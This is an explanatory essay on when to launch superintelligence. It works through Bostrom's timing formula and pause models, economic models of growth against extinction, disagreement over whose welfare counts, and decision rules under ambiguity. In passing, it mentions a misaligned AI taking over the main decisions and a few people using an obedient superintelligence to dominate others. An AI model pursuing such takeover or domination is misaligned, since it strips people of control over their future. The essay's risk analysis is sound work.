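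The comparison is closer once other new technologies are included. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese puts the combined step risk from engineered pandemics and other technological dangers, including unforeseen ones, at about 8% this century. His best argument for hurrying is that superintelligence, if it comes first and is safe, can help humanity through these other transitions, whereas if it comes last, humanity has to survive all of them unaided. He leaves the comparison unresolved because the other dangers may be larger than estimated or growing.

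Spread evenly over a century, however, the 8% risk from other dangers is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, while McAleese guesses that safety research reduces risk by a full point a year. The case for hurrying therefore holds only if the other dangers are concentrated in the near future, or if safety research is much less productive than he guesses. He also suggests slowing the other dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that waiting longer for AI would add less risk from other sources. He still doubts that a delay of several centuries would be wise, since the returns to research are likely to diminish.

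### Bostrom's timing formula

Bostrom keeps the structure of Binder's problem but changes the objective to the expected remaining years of life of people alive today. Ordinary deaths now count against waiting, and they are far more common than the destruction of civilisations.

His model has five quantities. The hazard rates m₀ and m₁ are the same as before. The starting launch risk, p₀, is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone. The time until launch, in years, is t. The last is r, the continuous rate at which safety research reduces launch risk. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, then r = −ln(1 − g), where ln is the natural logarithm, so a fall of 10% a year gives an r of about 0.105. Launch risk at time t is p₀e^(−rt), and expected remaining life is

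E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × (1/m₁)

The first term is the number of years people live while waiting. The second is the product of the share of people still alive at launch, the chance that the launch goes well, and the years each survivor can expect afterwards.

The best date is where E(t) stops rising and starts to fall, so its derivative there is zero. Taking the derivative, dividing by e^(−m₀t) and multiplying by m₁ leaves

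m₁ − m₀ + (m₀ + r) × p₀e^(−rt) = 0

Solving for t gives the best launch time:

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting never pays and the best time is now.

Suppose m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and the starting risk is 50%. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the expression in brackets is 0.5 × 0.130 / 0.0243, or about 2.68. Its natural logarithm is 0.987, and dividing by 0.105 gives a wait of about 9.4 years. If the risk falls by 50% a year, the same steps give 3.9 years. If it falls by only 1% a year, the expression is below 1, so the planner should launch at once.

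In the 10% case, waiting raises expected remaining life from 700 years to about 910. About 21% of the people alive at the start die before the launch.

The equation before the last one also contains a simpler rule, which follows by rearrangement. When waiting is optimal, launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

With safety progress of 10% a year, the risk level at which to launch is about 19%. This level doesn't depend on the starting risk. A planner who starts at 80% waits 13.8 years and one who starts at 50% waits 9.4, but both launch at about 19%. One who starts at 15% is already below that level and launches immediately. With no safety progress, r is zero and the level is 97%, the limit from the now-or-never test. If life after launch were endless, m₁ would be zero and the level would be m₀/(m₀ + r), which is Binder's rule with a person's risk of death in place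 of civilisation's.

Comparing one year's gain with one year's loss shows why the rule works. If the launch risk is 50%, a year of 10% progress lowers it by about five percentage points. A person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but half of those who die would have been killed by the launch anyway, so the loss is about 1.25 points and waiting is clearly better. As the risk falls, each year's 10% reduction gains less, and more of those who die while waiting would have survived a launch. At a risk of 19%, the gain and the loss are both about two points. If progress is only 1% a year, even the first year's gain is just half a point, which is less than the 1.25-point loss, so there is no reason to wait.

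Bostrom tabulates the best wait for many combinations, including these:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | None | None | 58.1 years |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
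| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The best launch time is more than a decade away only when the starting risk is high and progress is slow to moderate. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast, and usually achieves too little to be worthwhile if progress is very slow.

McAleese guesses that the risk from launching AI starts at 50% and that safety research lowers it by one percentage point a year. This guess gives opposite answers in the two kinds of model, and the calculations differ only in what the planner is trying to protect. For the average person in Bostrom's model, waiting the first year loses about 1.2 points, after counting the small value of the year itself. That is more than the one point gained in safety, so the planner should launch at once. For a planner who cares only about civilisation's survival and faces McAleese's state risks,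 the same wait loses less than a hundredth of a point, so delay is much better.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The formula assumes that safety research advances at a constant rate and that someone could launch today. Bostrom's multiphase model drops both assumptions. In the first phase, capable systems do not exist yet, so researchers study weaker predecessors and guess which methods will carry over. In the second, a capable system exists but nobody has deployed it at scale. Researchers can then examine the actual system, test it in confinement and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects rapid progress at the start of this phase, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

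The first three columns of the table below give his assumptions for one scenario, in which capable systems already exist. The last two show the result of applying the launch rule from his simpler formula to each stage.

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch if risk is below | Risk at end of stage, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First burst | 0.3 years | 70% | 2% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 8% | 26% |
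| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 32% | 20% |
| Long tail | No end | 2% | 54% | – |

A planner who starts with a 50% risk should wait through the first two stages, because the risk stays well above the launch level. After 1.3 years the risk is 26%. Safety progress then slows, which raises the launch level to 32%, so the risk is now below it and the planner should launch. Bostrom's own calculation, which adds discounting, risk aversion and a better quality of life after launch, also gives 1.3 years. His answers cluster at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years because a stage ends at each of those times and waiting starts to reduce the risk more slowly. Across his eight scenarios, the best pause for a starting risk of 50% ranges from 3.6 months to 4.1 years.

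He then lets the planner shorten the first phase as well. Suppose that capable systems would normally arrive in five years, with launch risk falling by 5% a year until then. For a starting risk of 50%, the best plan is to obtain the capability immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch risk is then 26%, compared with 20% if the planner had waited the full five years before the same pause. Waiting would have removed six percentage points of risk, but about 12% of the people alive today would have died in that time. Bostrom sums up this result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best plan depends on the starting risk, however. If it is 80% in the same scenario, the best plan is to let the first phase run its full five years and then pause for 2.2 years.

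The advice to hurry also assumes that the burst of progress will be equally productive whenever it comes. But researchers might need the earlier years to develop the tools and train the people that make a burst possible. If hurrying reduced the later gains by much, there would be no case for it.

The other assumption is that the pause will happen. If developers instead launch as soon as they have a capable system, the slower approach is better. With the same starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, Bostrom's simple formula gives 700 expected years of life for a launch today and about 762 for a launch in five years. Anyone who supports a fast approach because of this model should therefore be confident that the pause will follow and will not backfire.

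### How far to trust the models

#### A single launch date

Bostrom expects the same trade-offs to apply even if deployment is gradual. Some of them would, but the choice could be less like a single gamble. Part of the medical benefit might arrive before the most dangerous step, and problems with early systems could lead developers to change their plans.

Assuming a single launch also puts all the danger from AI on one day. If Nielsen is right that even obedient AI will speed up the discovery of destructive technologies, some danger will remain after a successful launch. An additional catastrophe risk of 0.5% a year would cut life expectancy after launch from 1,400 years to about 175. In the worked example with 10% progress, the best wait would then lengthen from 9.4 years to about 11.6.

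#### The rate of safety progress

The answer in the worked example depends heavily on the rate r, which nobody has measured. Measuring it would require knowing the launch risk at two dates, and nobody can measure that risk at even one date.

How quickly risk would fall over time is also a guess. In Bostrom's simple model, the remaining risk falls by a constant fraction each year, so it never reaches zero. McAleese expects progress to slow as the easy problems run out, but he also expects more researchers to join the field and their work to become more relevant as the first superintelligence approaches. He supposes that these effects combine to make risk fall in a roughly straight line, which would bring a 50% risk to zero in 50 years. Both assume that progress comes with time, but a pause that also stopped safety research would produce no progress.

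Mistakes about r also do unequal harm. If a planner expects 10% progress and waits 9.4 years, but the true rate is 1%, expected life falls from 700 years to about 612. If a planner expects 1% progress and launches immediately, but the true rate is 10%, expected life is 700 years when it could have been 910. In this example, the mistaken launch loses more than twice as many years as the mistaken wait. Small errors in the launch date matter much less. With 10% progress, launching at five or 15 years instead of 9.4 reduces expected life by only about 4%.

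#### The 1,400 years

The exact length of life after a successful launch matters little once it is very long. In the example with 10% progress, reducing it from 1,400 years to 200 lengthens the best wait only from 9.4 years to 11.2. With a more modest extension that gave people 60 years after launch, the best wait would be about 19.5 years. If progress were 1% a year, the same 60 years would change the best choice from launching at once to waiting about 74 years, by which time more than four-fifths of today's population would have died. The recommendation to launch early despite slow safety progress therefore depends on a superintelligence defeating ageing.

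The models also assume that mortality drops at the moment of launch, although Bostrom says medical discoveries by systems just short of AGI would need clinical trials and then time to spread around the world. If people also had to wait ten years for treatments after a successful launch, the benefit would shrink by about a fifth, but the best launch date would barely change.

#### Longer lives without superintelligence

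Ordinary medicine, or AI tools well short of superintelligence, might also slow ageing. People would then lose less by waiting. If the yearly risk of death were half its present level from the start, the 9.4-year wait would lengthen to about 15 years.

Bostrom considers a more extreme case, in which mortality before launch falls to the level he expects after it. In the scenario where capable systems already exist, the best pause for a starting risk of 50% rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 years with a lower discount rate. He also describes a world where people expect the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years to launch might then make sense, because those 50 years would carry about the same risk of death as fewer than ten years today.

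Critics point out that he never estimates how likely a breakthrough in life extension is without superintelligence. He divides safety progress into stages and calculates results for eight scenarios, but gives this possibility only a short discussion and some what-if tables. His main results in effect assume that it won't happen. He reasonably says that it is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away, but an expected breakthrough can matter before it arrives. A person of 30 who expects effective anti-ageing treatment by 60 has much more to lose from a failed launch today. The objection weakens the recommendations for early, high-risk launches more than it does the case for a short pause.

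#### What Bostrom claims for them

Bostrom does not present the results as a policy. He advises readers of the online version not to fixate on the specific numbers. In a reply to critics there, he says he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be one part of a more plausible view. He also notes in the paper that the models assume someone can choose the launch date, when no one has full control of it.

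One commenter predicted that people would ignore these qualifications and cite the surgery comparison and the harbor slogan as support for going faster. Bostrom replied that this was plausible.

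## How much does the answer depend on whose welfare counts?

The choice between the person-affecting and impersonal views can move the best launch date by more than a century. Suppose launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, while other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year. A planner who counts only the remaining years of people alive today should launch at once, while one who cares only whether humanity survives should wait about 170 years.

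### Present people and future people

Bostrom has argued from both points of view, 23 years apart. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* takes the impersonal view and finds that even very long delays to technology can be best if they lower existential risk, because a delay loses only some of the time in which people could have flourished, while an existential catastrophe loses all of it. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose only 1% of that time, so waiting that long would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of survival by one percentage point.

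This assumes that waiting is safe. If other dangers had a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year, about ten years of waiting would cancel the one-percentage-point gain.

In Bostrom's 2026 paper, which takes the person-affecting view, waiting a year is as bad as adding about 1.2 percentage points to a 50% launch risk. Cutting that risk by one point is therefore worth waiting about ten months, compared with ten million years in the impersonal example.

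The two results are compatible because they measure different losses. Someone who dies in 2035 gains nothing from a launch in 2036, however long humanity lasts. On the impersonal view, later generations still get nearly all the benefit. Bostrom planned to analyse the impersonal view in the 2026 paper too, but he left it out because of length and says he may never get to it.

### The dispute over counting only living people

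The paper surprised people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls it "a bit of a shock" and reads it as mostly favouring a rush towards superintelligence. That reading fits Bostrom's advice on reaching the capability, but it fits his advice on deployment less well, because there he often recommends a pause.

Critics of the online version object that the ethical assumption settles the answer before the modelling starts. If only living people count, and only superintelligence can save them from ageing, almost any gamble looks worthwhile. One critic asks readers to imagine that everyone becomes infertile but lives happily until death. Most people would call this a catastrophe, but there is little wrong with it if only the welfare of living people counts. The critic also complains that the paper omits its condition when it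 calls surgery the appropriate analogy.

Bostrom replied that he had stated in the subtitle that the paper was about existing people, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a view without endorsing it. He added that governments act more like agents of their current citizens than of all possible future people. For example, they spend far more on amenities for the living than on nuclear waste, and they leave debts to their successors.

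The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. The critic has the stronger point, because Bostrom's evidence shows that governments give future people a low weight, but he gives them none in his model. When the number of future people is large, even a modest weight can move the launch date by decades.

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would pass his now-or-never test, since 3% of 1,400 is 42 years and the average person has only 40 years left without it. Most people would find that deal monstrous. The objection applies to any method that adds up years of life regardless of who gets them. Counting future generations doesn't remove it,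 because the surviving 3% could rebuild, so this launch would still be better on the impersonal view than one with a 97% chance of extinction.

A broader person-affecting view would count what living people want as well as how long and how well they live. Many want their children to outlive them and want humanity to continue. Bostrom expects the effects of concern for relatives to roughly cancel out, because an old person may favour delay for the sake of a grandchild and a young one may favour speed for the sake of a parent. The wish for humanity to continue has no opposing wish to offset it and clearly favours caution, but he leaves it for a separate analysis.

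### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Even if only living people count, the best date depends on how they value their future years. The basic timing formula gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as a year now. People who care less about the distant future can apply a discount rate, written ρ, which reduces the value of a future year by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting. They may also expect life after a successful launch to be better than life today.

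Bostrom adds both to the formula. As before, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after launch, q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of life before and after, and r is the rate of safety progress. After some rearrangement, his launch rule says to launch when the risk has fallen to

p* = [(m₀ + ρ) − (q₀/q₁) × (m₁ + ρ)] / (m₀ + ρ + r)

For a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the rule gives these waits:

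| Life after launch | No discounting | 3% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years | 5.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years | 2.4 years |

Discounting delays the launch in the first row and brings it forward in the other two, because it has two opposing effects. It shrinks the reward, since most of the extra centuries lie far in the future. At a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, while the 40 years people expect without superintelligence are worth 18. This lowers the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice from 97% to 44%. But discounting also makes people impatient for a better life to begin. In this example, the second effect is larger, and discounting brings the launch forward, once life after launch is about 23%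 better than life now.

Without discounting, the quality of life after a successful launch hardly affects how long to wait, because that life would last so long that people mainly want to maximise their chance of reaching it. With discounting, a better future shortens the wait, but only to a point. At a 3% discount rate, the wait never falls below about 3.6 years, however good life would be afterwards, because nobody can enjoy it if the launch fails.

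People may also value their first extra decades more than their last. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Bostrom assumes, based on studies of people's choices about length of life, that doubling someone's discounted years raises the value of those years by only about 67%. When life after launch is twice as good and the discount rate is 3%, this assumption lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to about 8.4. A much more cautious planner, for whom each doubling adds the same amount of value, would wait about 13 years.

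All these changes move the date by years. A planner who counts only the living must be extremely patient or cautious to reach an answer anywhere near the impersonal one.

### Who gains from an early launch?

Considering only the average person hides large conflicts between people's interests. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch. The old and sick may not live to see a later one, and those with bad lives have less to lose and more to gain.

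His basic formula shows how much people's interests can differ. With the same starting risk and 10% progress, someone who expects to live another ten years should want a launch in about four months, while someone who expects to live another 60 should want to wait 12.7 years. These figures are rough because the formula treats each person's risk of death as constant, when it actually rises with age.

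Some ethical views give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this priority would make the best date earlier. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite their younger populations, so they have less time to wait.

Who counts as worst off also depends on whether we measure years remaining, which gives extra weight to the old, or years already lived, which gives it to the young. Bostrom rejects years already lived with an example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a therapy, when there is only one dose. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have the stronger claim. He prefers to compare total lifespans, which makes people of around 80 in rich countries the worst off. They have missed the decades of medical progress that the young can look forward to, and they have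 not yet outlived the average as centenarians have.

The "full cup" objection holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but that living far beyond 70 adds little to a life that is already complete. If that is right, a successful launch is worth much less, although a better quality of life would still count in its favour. The young would have the most to lose, because a failed launch could deprive them of the normal lifespan that the old have already had. The best launch date would therefore be much later.

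Bostrom replies that people undervalue extreme old age because they associate it with illness, loneliness and decline, which successful AI might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living even in poor health, but much weaker evidence that the 900th year of a life would be worth as much as the 30th, as the 1,400-year figure assumes.

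Another weakness of the claim about the poor is that it assumes the benefits of a successful launch would reach them. Bostrom acknowledges that people in the leading country, or those who take part in the launch, might gain far more than others, but he sets this aside as a separate question. Critics describe a worse possibility, in which a few people control an obedient superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else. Such a launch would count as safe in the model because nobody dies. Those with the least power today would probably fare worst, so for them the case for an early launch depends on who will control the system.

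### Economic growth against extinction

In Bostrom's model, people gain mainly extra years of life. Economists more often ask how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones imagines a planner who chooses how long to run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Reviewing the paper, Bostrom notes that the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer.

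A simple version of the problem shows why. Let consumption grow at a rate g while AI runs, and let the yearly risk of extinction be δ. If u(c) is the welfare that people get from consuming c, the planner chooses the running time T that maximises

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first part is the chance of surviving and the second is the welfare of the survivors. The derivative is zero when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

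The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. This value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from further consumption. If the value is six today, AI adds 10% a year to consumption, and the risk is 1% a year, the planner should stop when the value reaches ten.

Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so growth is always worth having. The planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a total extinction risk of 33% in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. Logarithmic utility corresponds to a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, and higher coefficients mean stronger risk aversion. At a coefficient of 2, welfare has a ceiling, however much consumption grows. The planner then stops after about four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk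 of about 4%.

Jones also lets AI lower mortality, which greatly increases the risk his planner will accept, so the case for accepting large risks depends mostly on medicine. Additional years of life do not lose value the way additional consumption does. In the example with a ceiling, even unlimited consumption would justify a one-time extinction risk of only about 14%. Halving everyone's death rate would double their remaining years. For a planner who values those years equally and counts only living people, that would justify a risk of up to 50%, even with no rise in consumption.

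Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, leave longer lives out of their main calculations. They compare a world where growth continues at 1.75% a year with one where AI takes over the main decisions and raises growth to 30%, but may be misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with human welfare. At a discount rate of 3%, they find the following limits:

| | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 1.5 |
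|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | 45% | 0.28% |
| Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | 42 years after takeover | 196 years after takeover |

They consider 1.5 realistic and conclude that a careful planner would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe. They accept that higher risk aversion or slower growth would lower the limit further, and that logarithmic utility would reverse the result.

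The 0.28% figure should carry little weight, however, because it depends on how rich people already are in the model. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence level. Their results can be reproduced with a starting level of about 47,000 times subsistence, which is roughly the figure for a rich country's yearly consumption per person in dollars if one dollar counts as subsistence. At that level, people already have more than 99% of the welfare that consumption could ever give them, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. If the starting level is 50 times subsistence instead, the acceptable risk rises to about 9%. That limit would still rule out a launch at the risk levels many insiders name, but it is about 30 times the published figure.

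Growiec and Prettner include future people but discount everyone's welfare by date. At 3% a year, the welfare of people living a century from now counts for only about 5% of ours. A planner with logarithmic utility would therefore accept certain extinction in 42 years in exchange for faster growth until then. A planner who discounted at only 0.2% would insist on at least 267 years before extinction.

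When the danger is immediate extinction, a more patient planner may accept more risk or less, depending on risk aversion. Under logarithmic utility, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 45% to 88%, because the planner gives more weight to endless growth. With risk aversion of 1.5, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%, because slower growth also brings utility close to its ceiling eventually.

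### How much is a lower risk worth?

Jones (2025) considers a planner who can pay to make the launch safer, rather than one who only chooses whether to launch. The value of a year of life gives a first estimate of how much to pay. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, a 1% chance of losing 40 remaining years is equivalent to losing about 2.4 years of consumption. Removing that risk would then be worth about 12% of consumption a year for 20 years. This estimate counts only people alive today.

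Growiec and Prettner reach much larger figures for a world that AI has made rich. With logarithmic utility, 30% growth and 3% discounting, they find that people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At that growth rate, consumption would return to its original level in about seven years, even with the cut. Unlike the tolerable risk, this result doesn't depend heavily on the starting level of consumption. At 50 times subsistence, people would still give up about 75%.

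Growiec and Prettner compare these sums with the roughly $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, and conclude that society is investing far too little. Even someone who thinks the risk is small would find it hard to dispute that society is investing too little. But these sums are what it would be worth paying to remove the risk completely. The right budget also depends on how much each extra dollar reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

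### Could faster growth lower the total risk?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, and later Aschenbrenner with Philip Trammell, argue that growth can reduce danger, whereas the models so far treat it as a reason to accept danger. Aschenbrenner's 2020 model suggests that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but too poor to spend heavily on protection. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and safety matters more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. In the model, the yearly risk of extinction first rises and then falls.

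In the 2025 version, as Growiec and Prettner describe it, the hazard rate is

m = m̃ × C^ε × x^β

Here C is consumption, x is the share of output that people consume rather than use to reduce risk, m̃ sets the overall level of risk, and ε and β measure how strongly consumption and safety spending affect the risk. Growth in C raises the risk. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if x falls towards zero fast enough, which means eventually devoting almost all output to safety.

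Faster growth can reduce total risk by shortening the dangerous period. Suppose the risk of extinction is 0.2% a year for 100 years, until society becomes rich enough to protect itself. The total risk is about 18%. If growth doubles and the period lasts only 50 years, the total falls to under 10%, even though the danger arrives sooner.

This argument works for what McAleese calls state risks, such as nuclear war, but not for step risks, such as the first superintelligence. Launching a dangerous superintelligence ten years earlier doesn't make the launch any safer, and it leaves less time for safety research. The model also depends on governments responding by spending more on safety, which they may not do if each waits for the others. So the argument is much stronger for general economic growth, and perhaps for faster growth from limited AI tools, than for an early launch.

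### When people disagree about values

More research into launch risk cannot settle a disagreement about whether future people count. Acting on whichever moral view seems most likely to be right ignores the chance that it is wrong. If an impersonal planner delayed launch for the sake of future people and was wrong to count them, billions of people could die during an unnecessary wait.

Another response is to weight each view and add up the results. This needs a common scale, and the choice of scale can determine the answer. The next table assumes a starting launch risk of 50%, a background risk to civilisation of 0.1% a year, and no discounting. A planner who values the two goals equally would consider a safe future for humanity as important as 1,400 more years of life for everyone alive today.

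| What the planner values | Wait if risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the years of people alive today | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Both goals equally | None | 16 years | 4.9 years |
| Humanity's survival ten times as much | 166 years | 31 years | 6.9 years |
| Only humanity's survival | 170 years | 38 years | 8.4 years |

If safety progress is rapid, planners with opposite values differ by less than five years on when to launch. If it is slow, giving survival ten times as much weight changes the answer from launching immediately to waiting 166 years. If the impersonal view counts every possible future person in full, the value it assigns to them is so large that even a small credence in that view determines the answer.

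Bostrom suggests instead treating the person-affecting view as one group in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly whose members represent different moral views and bargain with each other. Bargaining doesn't need a common scale, because each group can give way on what it cares about least. The impersonal group could support a serious effort to slow ageing without superintelligence, and in return the person-affecting group could accept a longer wait, which would do less harm if people aged more slowly. Faster safety research would also suit both groups and, like slower ageing, would make their moral disagreement matter less without resolving it.

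A planner who bargains between moral views is still deciding on other people's behalf. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or company heads, whose careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk, to make the actual decision. Changing risk aversion alone moves the acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner's model from 0.28% to 45%, so the decision-makers' attitude to risk matters a great deal.

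They also warn against treating a risk to humanity as a sum of personal risks. If eight billion people each faced an independent 10% risk of death, about 7.2 billion would survive. If they all shared a single 10% risk, there would be a 10% chance that everyone would die. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases, but someone who would accept the first gamble could reasonably refuse the second.

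A launch also raises a problem of consent. If it succeeded, anyone who didn't want to live for centuries could decline the life-extending treatment, but nobody could decline the risk of the launch. People not yet born cannot consent to anything.

Leaving the date to whoever is in charge at the time could also cause too much delay. Bostrom points out that if decision-makers are always healthy and middle-aged, each group may prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then a new group with the same preference will have replaced it. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries more about it if a single government or international body controls the timing.

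## Which decision rules work without agreed probabilities?

People who agree about whose welfare counts may still disagree about how likely a launch is to go wrong. The usual advice is to settle on a best guess and maximise expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Several other rules don't rely on a single guess. These rules can lead to different policies given the same facts, so choosing a rule is part of the decision.

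### Ellsberg's urns

The best-known challenge to the usual advice is Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). It describes two urns, one with 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the urn whose contents they know.

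No probabilities fit these choices. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red seems to think that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn. The same person also prefers the known urn when betting on black, so they seem to think the same about black. Both beliefs can't be right, because the two chances have to add up to 100%.

Ellsberg's other example uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, yet would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Within each pair, both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so only the chances of red and black should matter, and anyone who prefers red in the first pair should prefer "red or yellow" in the second.

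The flip violates the sure-thing principle, under which people should ignore any result that their options share. The statistician Leonard Savage had made it an axiom of rational choice, and he proved that anyone who obeys all his axioms acts as though they had a probability for every event. Ellsberg gathered his answers informally, though he cites a similar experiment that supports them. He found that several people who knew the axioms well, including Savage, wanted to keep their choices even after thinking them over.

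Ellsberg calls the missing factor ambiguity. It depends on how much information people have, how reliable it is and how consistent it is. He expects ambiguity to be high where evidence is scarce or experts differ widely, as in research and development. Forecasts about transformative AI fit that description well.

The preference may have more than one psychological source. Miao and Zhong (2023) note that John Maynard Keynes described a similar preference in 1921 and attributed it to different tastes for different sources of uncertainty, whereas Ellsberg attributed it to a pessimistic weighting of the urn's possible contents. In two experiments, Miao and Zhong found substantial links between people's attitudes to several kinds of uncertainty, including compound risk, in which a lottery with known odds sets the odds of another. If people who avoid the unknown urn also avoid compound lotteries,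 missing information cannot be the whole explanation.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians hold that a rational person has a probability for everything that matters to a choice. Ellsberg imagines a Bayesian complaining that his subjects count the bad possibilities twice. This Bayesian would say that a best guess already includes those possibilities, weighted by how likely they seem, so giving them more weight afterwards is a mistake.

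Bayesians can also point out that Ellsberg's subjects may want to undo their own decisions. Suppose someone chooses to bet on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow" and then learns that the ball is not yellow. They now hold a bet on black, and since they preferred red to black at the start, they may pay to switch. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have won. A government that chose AI policy this way could adopt a plan that it expects to abandon partway through.

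Ellsberg's cautious chooser replies that a best guess is good enough when betting pennies. With important stakes, the chooser also wants to know how badly an option might do if the guess is wrong. Ellsberg combines the two concerns in an index:

index = ρ × (expected value on the best guess) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected value on any reasonable probabilities)

The number ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures confidence in the best guess. When ρ is 1, the chooser maximises expected value. People seem to make a similar trade-off. Many still prefer the known urn when only 49 of its 100 balls would win, but they switch to the unknown urn once the known urn's odds are bad enough.

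He argued that nobody had shown such caution to be irrational, though he did not claim to have shown that it was rational, and he included himself among those who choose this way. The Bayesian objection about reversed plans is serious, but it applies to how people combine probabilities, and a committee whose members disagree cannot use it to decide whose probabilities to adopt.

### One choice under several rules

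The next table uses invented scores to show how the rules differ. A planner can proceed now, delay while researchers work on safety, or forgo transformative AI altogether. Making it safe may be easy, possible with time, or impossible.

| Option (invented scores) | Safety is easy | Safety is solvable with time | Safety is unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed now | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Delay with safety work | 80 | 75 | 10 |
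| Forgo | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Delay scores a little less than proceeding if safety is easy, because people wait longer for the benefits. It scores 10 if safety is unsolvable, because people at least live longer before the launch.

A planner who gives each state the same probability gets expected values of 40 for proceeding, 55 for delaying and 30 for forgoing, and so delays. Other probabilities can reverse this. Proceeding has a higher expected value than delaying when

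20 × P(easy) > 55 × P(solvable with time) + 10 × P(unsolvable)

If safety is either easy or impossible, extra time cannot help, and proceeding is better than delaying once the chance that safety is easy exceeds one third. If safety is certainly solvable but may take time, that chance must exceed 73% for proceeding to be better. As in the timing models, the value of delay depends on whether researchers would use the time productively.

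Maximin, the rule in Gardiner's version of precaution, chooses the option whose worst result is best. The worst results here are 0, 10 and 30, so a planner who uses maximin forgoes the technology.

Hurwicz's rule, which takes its name from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, also counts the best result. The planner picks a weight α for the worst result and gives the remaining weight to the best:

score = α × worst + (1 − α) × best

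When α is 1, the rule is the same as maximin, and when α is 0, it uses only the best case. With these scores, the planner proceeds if α is below two thirds, delays if it is between two thirds and about 0.71, and forgoes development if it is higher.

Minimax regret compares each option with what the planner could have had. If safety turns out to be easy, a planner who delayed gets 80 instead of 100, which is a regret of 20. The full set of regrets is:

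| Option | Safety is easy | Safety is solvable with time | Safety is unsolvable | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed now | 0 | 55 | 30 | 55 |
| Delay with safety work | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Forgo | 70 | 45 | 0 | 70 |

The planner chooses the option with the smallest figure in the last column, which is delay.

Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret use no information about likelihood. Ellsberg observes that theorists usually recommend such rules for cases of complete ignorance, which he considers rare or nonexistent. Someone who cannot give exact odds can usually still rule some out. In his three-colour urn, for instance, everyone knows that a third of the balls are red.

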